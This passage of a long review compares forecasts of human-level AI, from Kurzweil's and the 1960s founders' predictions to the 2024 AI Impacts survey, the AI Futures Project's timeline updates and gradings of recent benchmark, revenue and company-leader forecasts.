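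Kurzweil expected growth to speed up, with each doubling taking less time than the last. Luu, in *futurist predictions*, traces this to a badly fitted curve. Kurzweil had plotted the progress of silicon chips together with one much older point from before silicon, which bent the curve upwards. Chip engineers at the time expected growth to slow, because smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Luu remembers that undergraduates learned this in class. Moravec assumed steadier growth, and his forecast did much better, though he also had a lower target to hit.

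Kurzweil extended his law of accelerating returns to the evolution of life. Armstrong and colleagues could find no evolutionary biologist who agreed with this extension, and they point out that a few more meteor impacts could have delayed life on Earth by millions of years. They take the law seriously only for computing, where it is hard to think of a small accident that would have stopped progress.

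### The audits for 2009 and 2019

The 1999 book lists many predictions for both 2009 and 2019, so scorers can compare one forecaster's record over ten years and over twenty. Armstrong and colleagues split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. The volunteers counted a prediction as correct if it had come true by 2011, and they made 531 assessments in total. One volunteer assessed all 172 statements, but giving each volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about a percentage point.

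Armstrong later ran a similar audit of 105 predictions for 2019, with 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

| Share of assessments | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Could not decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

The share judged at least weakly true fell from 42% to 24%. Different people scored the two lists, which don't cover the same subjects, so lead time may not explain the whole drop. Many of the failed predictions were about virtual reality. Kurzweil expected phone calls in 2019 to include three-dimensional images realistic enough to make people think the other caller was in the room, and artificial touch that felt fully real.

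Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% impressive for such specific predictions. But in his own reviews, Kurzweil had counted 102 out of 108 predictions and 127 out of 147 as correct. Luu's score of 7% was for the list behind a widely repeated claim of 86% accuracy. The scores differ partly because they cover different lists and follow different rules, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* discusses how hard his predictions are to pin down. But no independent scorer came close to his own figures. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that people should trust his model of exponential trends more than his personal judgement, since someone who marks his misses as hits can't learn from them. The later 2019 results suggest that even the model is less reliable for predicting what people will do with faster computers.

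Kurzweil's best-known forecast about intelligence, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, is still open. In the test, judges hold typed conversations with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. In five-minute conversations, judges have already picked a language model as the human more often than they picked the real person, but Kurzweil's 2002 bet on the forecast requires two-hour interviews.

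## What experts expect in 2026

Recent forecasts of when machines will reach human-level intelligence range from 2027 to late this century, and some researchers think they already have. The forecasters disagree about AI, but they have also answered different questions, and a change in wording alone can change the forecast by decades.

### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about AI timelines four times, so its surveys are the best record of how opinion in the field has changed. In 2016 Katja Grace emailed people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them answered. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) put nearly the same questions to authors from the same conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) invited authors from six conferences and journals. The group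 ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 answers and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

The surveys ask when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also ask about the full automation of labour, when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

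| Survey | Responses | 50% date for HLMI | Lead time (years) | 50% date for all occupations | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | About 740 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 105 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 |

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* explains how AI Impacts calculates these dates. Half the respondents name the years by which they think the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half give probabilities for fixed years. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%, instead of simply taking the middle answer.

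The forecast date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. Most of that change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Impacts also expanded its survey from two venues to six in 2023, so a different mix of researchers may explain part of the jump. The date moved another five years earlier in 2024, but the group used the same six venues that year, so the expansion can't explain that shift.

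The 2042 date is probably later than a new survey would find, because the respondents answered before any of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed. AI Impacts also thinks its sample under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it sampled. Those researchers presumably expect HLMI sooner than the average academic does.

### Why the two questions give different dates

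An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for HLMI, but in the 2024 survey it was 56 years later. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi asked whether the respondents really expected the world to have such machines and "effectively sit on that for several generations".

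Respondents to both questions were told to consider what is feasible, not what firms will adopt. Some may have ignored this instruction, but many would have had to do so for slow adoption to explain a gap of half a century.

The order of the questions probably contributes. Alexander points out in *Through a Glass Darkly* that Grace asked about full automation at the end of a list of questions on specific occupations. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon's working day may notice difficulties that the words "every task" don't bring to mind. AI researchers also spend much of their time on short, self-contained test problems, and may think of those when they read "task".

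According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, but they think definitions and framing may contribute. Alexander argues that many respondents had never considered the question and made up an answer on the spot. He compares this to a 2010 poll in which more people supported "gays" serving in the military than supported "homosexuals" doing so. Smaller changes in wording also affect the answers. In 2016, respondents who were asked when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to perform a certain image-classification task said 2020, but those who were asked for the chance by 2026 also said 50%.

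AI Impacts' reanalysis pools both questions and gives a 20% chance by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103, that machines could do all tasks or occupations. This range is a fairer summary than 2047 alone, but it is too wide to be much use to anyone planning a career or a law. The direction of change is more reliable than the dates. Forecasts for both questions moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. Before that the direction was unclear, because between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved two years earlier while the occupations date moved 26 years later.

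### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people forecast, regularly surveys the same panel of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also asks superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Its question about AGI went out between 20 April and 11 May 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI means a commercially available system that does two things:

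- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more to run than five times what the equivalent human labour would cost.

The panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year they expected this to happen if it did. The median expert put the probability at 80%. If it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047.

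People who quote "AGI by 2050" from this survey usually drop the condition. If the median answers describe one typical expert, her chance of AGI by 2050 is only

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

She reaches an overall chance of 50% when the conditional probability is 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, halfway between the 50% she gives for 2050 and the 75% for 2065. That puts her unconditional median date at about 2057. (The median of one answer doesn't have to come from the same person as the median of another, so this is only approximate.)

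The Institute's definition is easier to meet than AI Impacts' definition of HLMI, which also covers physical work, allows no exceptions and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The AI Impacts respondents still gave the earlier date, and they answered sixteen months before the panel, so the definitions can't explain the difference. Having to wait until half the panel agrees may add a few years. The rest of the difference probably comes from who answered, since the panel includes many economists and policy researchers, and from how AI Impacts worded its question.

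METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task a system can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a skilled human would need. The median expert on the panel expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. That leaves about twenty years between AI reaching this level and AGI. The experts seem to think that most office work is much harder to automate than software, or that people will be slow to accept the evidence.

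Individual panelists disagree widely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own stated uncertainty. For example, when asked about the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts said about 81% or more and another quarter said about 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods.

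### Forecasts for the next ten years

Metaculus, a website where several thousand people forecast events and earn points for accuracy, gives much earlier dates, partly because it asks about something easier. Alexander describes its two main questions on general AI. The easier one requires a system that can pass the SAT, a US college entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one requires a system that has expert knowledge of every subject and can pass job interviews for programmers and build a Lego model. Both also require passing a Turing test, but a machine could meet either description without being able to do a nurse's or a lawyer's job. In July 2026 the site listed August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one.

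Alexander's own forecast is similar. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks there is an even chance that it will then take more than ten years for AI to actually do half of those jobs.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had worked on AI papers. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% in three to five years, and 3.9% never. The median answer was three to five years, or 2029 to 2031. Because the sample was small, each percentage could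 easily be off by about eight points.

The same respondents also gave answers that are hard to reconcile. About 66% said that AGI existed or would arrive within five years, but 52.4% said it needed a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% must have given both answers. They expect that breakthrough by about 2031, an optimism much like Minsky's in 1961.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

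The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, gives some of the earliest dates. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its dates have since moved later, then earlier. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

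They had two main reasons. The tasks that METR measures seemed to be getting longer faster than they had thought, doubling every four months or so. Kokotajlo had also decided that an automated coder needed to complete tasks of one working year 80% of the time, when he had previously required three years. A rough calculation shows how much each assumption matters. In April 2026 the best 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours. Getting from one to the other takes 10.4 doublings, so with steady growth an automated coder would arrive after

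10.4 × 4 ≈ 42 months,

in late 2029. Requiring three years of work would add only six months. A doubling time of 5.5 months, Kokotajlo's previous estimate, would add well over a year. Like Moravec's calculation of the brain's computing power, the result depends less on the target than on the rate of growth. And since steady growth gives late 2029, Kokotajlo's date of mid-2028 requires the growth to speed up. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that people strongly disagree about whether it will, and that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, if any does.

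On 5 November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in previous years, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI (consistent with 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4%.

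All six members who wrote the update now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their methods included extending trends in how much research Anthropic has automated and how much AI speeds up its staff. Most gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but several rely on measurements from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

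Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check the most important of those measurements. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the main evidence from their report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called that evidence proprietary. He agreed with many of the report's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work. If human-level machines were ten years away at the old pace, doubling the pace would make them five years away. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would put them between about three and nearly eight years away if the speed-up stayed constant, but the forecasts for 2027 depend on it continuing to grow.

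Before the report, Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman researcher was about 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks the chance of one in 2027 is slightly below 50%. He also thinks many people changed their minds too late, since the companies had been describing their faster progress for months.

### Company leaders and dissenters

Several people who run or advise AI companies give similarly early dates. Shane Legg, for example, puts the chance of AGI before 2028 at 65%. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, said in November that there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones notes that he spoke in a personal capacity and that even most people who fear such disasters think they are years away, not months. Murphy and colleagues found in 2025 that the vast majority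 of their panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues more cautiously that people should take seriously the possibility of fully automated AI research within a few years. Part of its evidence is that the best AI systems can now complete some research tasks that take human experts hours or days, while the best systems in 2023 could complete only tasks that take seconds. But it reports that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can solve.

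*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, makes the most specific case against the early dates. Naam compares them with records of how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier than METR's test tasks. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or the METR trend implied. Naam says he used little Anthropic data because Anthropic has not published any of comparable quality. The AI Futures Project relied heavily on Anthropic, so each side could be right about the companies it studied. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing the lengths of the real tasks its systems complete, but that information is probably close to what it considers proprietary.

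Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus also deny that AGI is here. Their objections, about driverless cars and months of human guidance, concern present systems and don't include a date. The 52.4% in the Cybernews survey who think a fundamental breakthrough is needed agree with them at least that current methods are not enough. Like Dreyfus, they could be right about the methods and still be surprised by how soon someone improves them.

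### Lead times in the 1960s and now

The writer Charles Platt observed that forecasters always seem to put transformative AI about thirty years away. The table below lists the main forecasts from both periods so that readers can check this. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) also reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, in which respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do most human professions about as well as a typical person by 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

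| Made in | By | Event | Central date | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Simon | Any work a man can do | 1980 | 20 |
| 1962 | Good | A machine that designs a better one | 1978 | 16 |
| 1964 | RAND panel, 19 answers in the last round | IQ score above 150 | 1990 | 26 |
| 1967 | Minsky | AI "substantially solved" | 1992–1997 | 25–30 |
| 1970 | Good | Ultraintelligent machine | 1994 | 24 |
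| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Adult human level | About 2014 | About 42 |
| 2012–2013 | Experts surveyed by Müller and Bostrom | Most human professions | 2040–2050 | 27–38 |
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 | 18 |
| May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute experts | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |
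| July 2026 | Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | Set of tests, including Lego | 2032 | 6 |
| October 2026 | 103 researchers surveyed by Cybernews | Wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 | 3–5 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | All white-collar work | About the start of 2028 | About 1 |

Up to 2016, the surveys support the joke about receding dates. In the 44 years from 1972 to 2016, the median date moved about 47 years later, from around 2014 to 2061. But the 2016 date was for a harder event, since doing every task better and more cheaply than people is harder than matching an adult's intelligence, as in the 1972 survey. Experts may therefore have become a little more optimistic even over that period.

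The pattern broke after 2016. AI researchers' lead time fell by 27 years by 2024, whereas it would have fallen by only eight if they had kept naming 2061. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours reviews five groups of experts and finds that all have shortened their estimates in recent years, although it considers none of the groups especially reliable.

Forecasts of narrower abilities changed less consistently. Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 answers for 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel. The typical date moved three years later, so the milestone was only three years closer after six years. A few dates moved much earlier, including the one for proving publishable theorems, which went from 2066 to 2037.

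Expected lead times would shorten if human-level machines were getting closer, but also if thousands of researchers were impressed by the same few products. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had already named the 2040s a decade before ChatGPT. Researchers in 2024 named the same decade for a harder task, so their date of 2042 would have been little surprise to someone who had accepted the older survey's dates.

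### How the methods differ

Current surveys are far larger than those of the 1960s, but a larger sample reduces only random error. A percentage from a random sample of 1,580 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, which is much smaller than the effect of question wording. About 90% of the researchers AI Impacts invited did not answer, so those who did may not be representative. RAND's panels were small, but their members had to read the arguments for unusually early and late dates before giving their final answers.

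Giving probabilities is a clearer improvement, since most of the founders gave none. A forecaster who says 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 shows how uncertain she is, and others can later score her forecast. But RAND's panelists also gave probabilities and were still overconfident, so asking for probabilities doesn't prevent overconfidence.

Respondents to an anonymous survey have little reason to exaggerate, but also little reason to think hard, because nobody will score them by name. Metaculus awards points for accuracy, but a question about 2032 won't award them for years. The AI Futures Project publishes its dates under its members' names, and in December 2025 it moved them later to match its model's results, which suggests it is honest. But it also campaigns for a pause in AI development, and early dates make a pause seem more urgent. AI companies have a more obvious interest in early dates,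 which attract investors. Samuel admitted that working for IBM had made his forecasts bolder, and some people at AI companies probably feel the same temptation.

Definitions have improved most since the 1960s. A scorer can check whether a system costs more than five times as much as a human worker, but not whether researchers have "substantially solved" the problem of artificial intelligence. More precise definitions also make it easier to see that current forecasters are predicting different events. A machine that did all office work better than people but could not unload a dishwasher would meet the definition used by Lifland and colleagues and, if it was cheap enough, the Forecasting Research Institute's. It would not count as HLMI in AI Impacts' surveys.

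## How recent AI forecasts have scored so far

AI researchers, superforecasters and company heads have made hundreds of forecasts for dates that have passed, mostly about what AI would be able to do within a few years. Unlike forecasts for 2042, these can be scored now. Most of the forecasts were too low for AI's performance on tests of mental ability. The errors in forecasts about physical tasks, and in those by company heads, were mostly overestimates.

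### Milestones in the surveys of researchers

In 2023 Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts for AI Impacts' 32 narrower milestones. He counted six that came earlier than the median forecast date and six that came later, and called this accuracy "mind-boggling".

The respondents judged the overall pace well but predicted poorly which tasks would come first. By the dates in Alexander's table, nine milestones were due before 2023. Winning at poker came on time and the other eight were late, three of them by a year or less. Six milestones expected in 2026, such as transcribing speech and writing simple Python programs, came four or five years early. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, games and robotics progressed more slowly than the respondents expected, while language and programming progressed faster.

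The survey offers very little evidence about robots, because only three of the 32 milestones were physical and only one of those is overdue. Respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021, and none could in 2023. Robots can fold clothes in 2026, but apparently still more slowly than a practised person. The median date for the other two milestones, winning a 5-kilometre race and assembling any Lego set, was 2026, so neither is late until the year ends.

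The 2022 survey repeated the questions, and by 2023 nine milestones had come earlier than its median forecasts. None could have been late yet, because the earliest median date was 2024. For eight of the nine, respondents had seen less than a 10% chance of success so soon. Three of the nine had happened before the survey. For example, a program beat top poker professionals in 2019, but respondents expected this in 2027. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, so the question must mean something harder. But ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which they had placed four to ten years away.

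The largest errors were in mathematics. The 2016 respondents expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a contest for university students, in 2051, and to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066. AI systems reached roughly the Putnam standard by the end of 2025. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). OpenAI announced a solution to one such problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to validate it. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis followed in November. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since cut that proof to less than 1% of its original length. If the proof counts despite Levent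 Alpöge's guidance, AI solved such a problem about two years after the survey, when the median forecast was about thirty.

### Tournaments and prize questions

By contrast, a July 2021 review of 64 early Metaculus questions on AI that had been resolved found weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress. The typical forecaster expected about 17 of 41 developments to happen, and 11 did. On 16 questions with numerical answers, eight results were higher than expected and eight lower, but only two fell inside the range that forecasters had given a 50% chance of containing the answer. If the ranges were well chosen and the questions independent, two or fewer would fall inside about one time in 500. The forecasters were therefore overconfident in both directions.

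Open Philanthropy had commissioned a further 111 questions with cash prizes in 2019, and 69 of them had resolved by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that the forecasts had no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. But forecasters had underestimated scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of those other measures are poor indicators of AI progress, such as one concerning the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

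Forecasters' errors on AI benchmarks became very large around 2022. In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted benchmark scores for June 2022. On MATH, which uses problems from school mathematics competitions, the best model had scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%. On MMLU, which uses multiple-choice questions in many subjects, they expected 57% and the best model scored 68%. Steinhardt said he had expected even less progress on MATH than they did. The next year he made his own forecasts for July 2023, and both results were near the middle of his ranges, so people can learn from such misses.

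Others made similar mistakes in a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. Across this question and three on benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

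The same improvement in language models caused all four surprises, so they are not independent failures. The tournament's individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

By December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel had seen several years of surprises, but its forecasts were still too low. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, and the Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the experts' 14% corresponds to about two.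 The experts were still wrong by years, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence of how much faster AI is moving than they think.

Some of these errors come from how people extend a trend. Todd, who made his own forecasts for the panel, says he hadn't appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a test can take about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise by two points in a year and adds two points for each later year will soon be making forecasts that are far too low.

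### The forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey about the coming year, and those who expected fast progress did better. Epoch AI reviewed the results. Most respondents came from the audience of AI Digest, a newsletter and website, and half of all respondents expected HLMI, in AI Impacts' sense, by 2030. Some starting scores rose while the survey was open because OpenAI announced a new model, o3.

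| Question | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software faults | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
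| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The one benchmark they overestimated, SWE-bench Verified, turned out to be faulty. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of its problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is

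0.276 × 0.594 ≈ 16%

of the whole benchmark, so 88% may have been out of reach for a model that hadn't seen the answers.

The revenue error is also partly excusable, because the starting figure was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. The forecasters had little past revenue data to extrapolate from. They may also have assumed that companies would be slow to pay for systems that did well on tests.

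### The grading of *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gave dates and figures that could be checked. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that, overall, the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, a development that was predicted to take ten months but took fifteen would have moved at 10/15, or 67%, of the predicted pace.

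The group reached that figure by averaging over categories, because seven of its 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete had grown at 66% of the pace in the graph the group first published, but that graph contained an error. It had grown at 104% of the pace in a trajectory from the group's model that matched the scenario's dates. OpenAI's annualised revenue, about $20 billion, was slightly above the scenario's figure.

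In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. Todd notes that the scenario predicted the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The group is grading its own work, but it published its errors and the spreadsheet it used to calculate the score.

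Opinions of the scenario have changed faster than the measurements. In November 2025, after the group had moved its dates later, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027 or in President Trump's second term. A year later, Mother Jones quoted Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all". Neither man has been proved right, because the scenario's main claim is about 2027. Progress through its early steps at 80% of the scenario's pace doesn't establish that the later ones will happen at all.

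The same caution applies to other grades for unfinished forecasts, because "on track" is the grader's own forecast that a prediction will come true. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It marks three major predictions as on track, one (that open-source models would fade) as clearly wrong, and the rest as open or too early to grade.

### Company heads and self-driving cars

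The best-known forecasts of AI's leading figures have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 12 by August 2026. The only hit was the Olympiad gold medal. The four misses were:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years. He added that it might take ten.
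- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Anthropic puts Claude's share of its own code at over 80% in May 2026, and few companies are likely to be ahead of it.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year. Counting this as a miss seems harsh. Like Minsky's "may" in 1961, it leaves nothing to score.

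The Ledger picks the loudest predictions, so its 20% hit rate has the same selection bias that makes the founders look worse than their field. The State of AI Report, an annual review, includes every one-year forecast it makes, but it grades them itself. Of 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, it counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate was 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Todd thinks the company heads were only a little too optimistic, and that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

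Forecasts about self-driving cars were too optimistic. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the taxi company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years, and Ford promised cars without steering wheels for 2021. In April 2019 Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla's robotaxis carried their first paying passengers in June 2025, in a small fleet with an employee in the front seat. The technology itself appeared roughly on time, since Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. The forecasts were much less accurate about how quickly it would spread to other cities and become cheap enough to run.

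### The direction of error, then and now

RAND's automation panel and most computer scientists surveyed in 1972 expected thinking machines too early, while researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2022 expected most milestones in language and mathematics too late. The heads of AI companies hold a position similar to that of the field's founders and, like them, have predicted advances too early. They have missed by less time than the founders did, but their forecasts also cover much shorter periods. Dividing the time an event took by the time the forecaster allowed makes the two eras easier to compare.

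| Forecast | Years allowed | Years taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell 1957: chess champion | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Samuel, early 1960s: go champion beaten | About 20 | About 52 | 2.6 |
| RAND panel 1964: IQ score above 150 | 26 | 59 or more | 2.3 or more |
| AI researchers 2016: simple Python programs | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| AI researchers 2016: theorems worthy of top journals | 50 | About 10, if guided proofs count | 0.2 |
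| AI researchers 2022: the five milestones ChatGPT met | 4–10 | 0.25 | Under 0.1 |
| Musk 2019: a million robotaxis | Under 2 | Over 7, still open | Over 4 |
| Amodei 2025: AI writes 90% of code | Up to 0.5 | Probably over 1 | Probably over 2 |

Amodei did about as badly as Samuel by this measure, and Musk about as badly as Simon. These are conspicuous examples, so the ratios show the range of errors, not the average. Household robots and other machines that act in the physical world have arrived later than forecast in both periods.

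### From two years to twenty

Accurate forecasts of next year's benchmark scores are little evidence that a forecaster is right about when AGI will arrive. Suppose two people both predict that AI will score 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025. One expects AGI in 2030, because she thinks a system that can solve such problems is nearly general. The other expects it in 2050, because he thinks the test leaves out most of what an office worker does. The actual score was 40.7%, so both predictions were very accurate, but the result gives no reason to prefer either AGI date.

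Real forecasters divide in much the same way. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who argues that AGI is decades away. They disagree mainly about how to interpret benchmarks. In the survey for 2025, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted about as accurately as those who expected them later. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found that short-range accuracy in its 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100.

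Prieto found that forecasts about two years ahead were no less accurate than those for under a year. This is mildly encouraging for twenty-year forecasts, but they look ten times as far ahead. Over two years, a forecaster can extend the current trend and assume that companies will keep spending more on computing power each year, but over twenty she has to judge when that spending will slow and whether anything will replace it. The AI Futures Project already expects growth in computing power for training to slow, which is partly why it gave later dates than a 65% pace alone would imply.

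The recent underestimates are still some reason to expect human-level AI sooner. If someone forecast it for the 2060s because research mathematics seemed to need another fifty years, that reason is gone. The underestimates matter much less to a forecast based on how long AI would take to learn plumbing or nursing, and the surveys don't record respondents' reasons. Naam's objection about messy work inside AI companies also still applies. The revenue figures, however, support earlier dates, since customers were paying for AI sooner than even enthusiasts expected.

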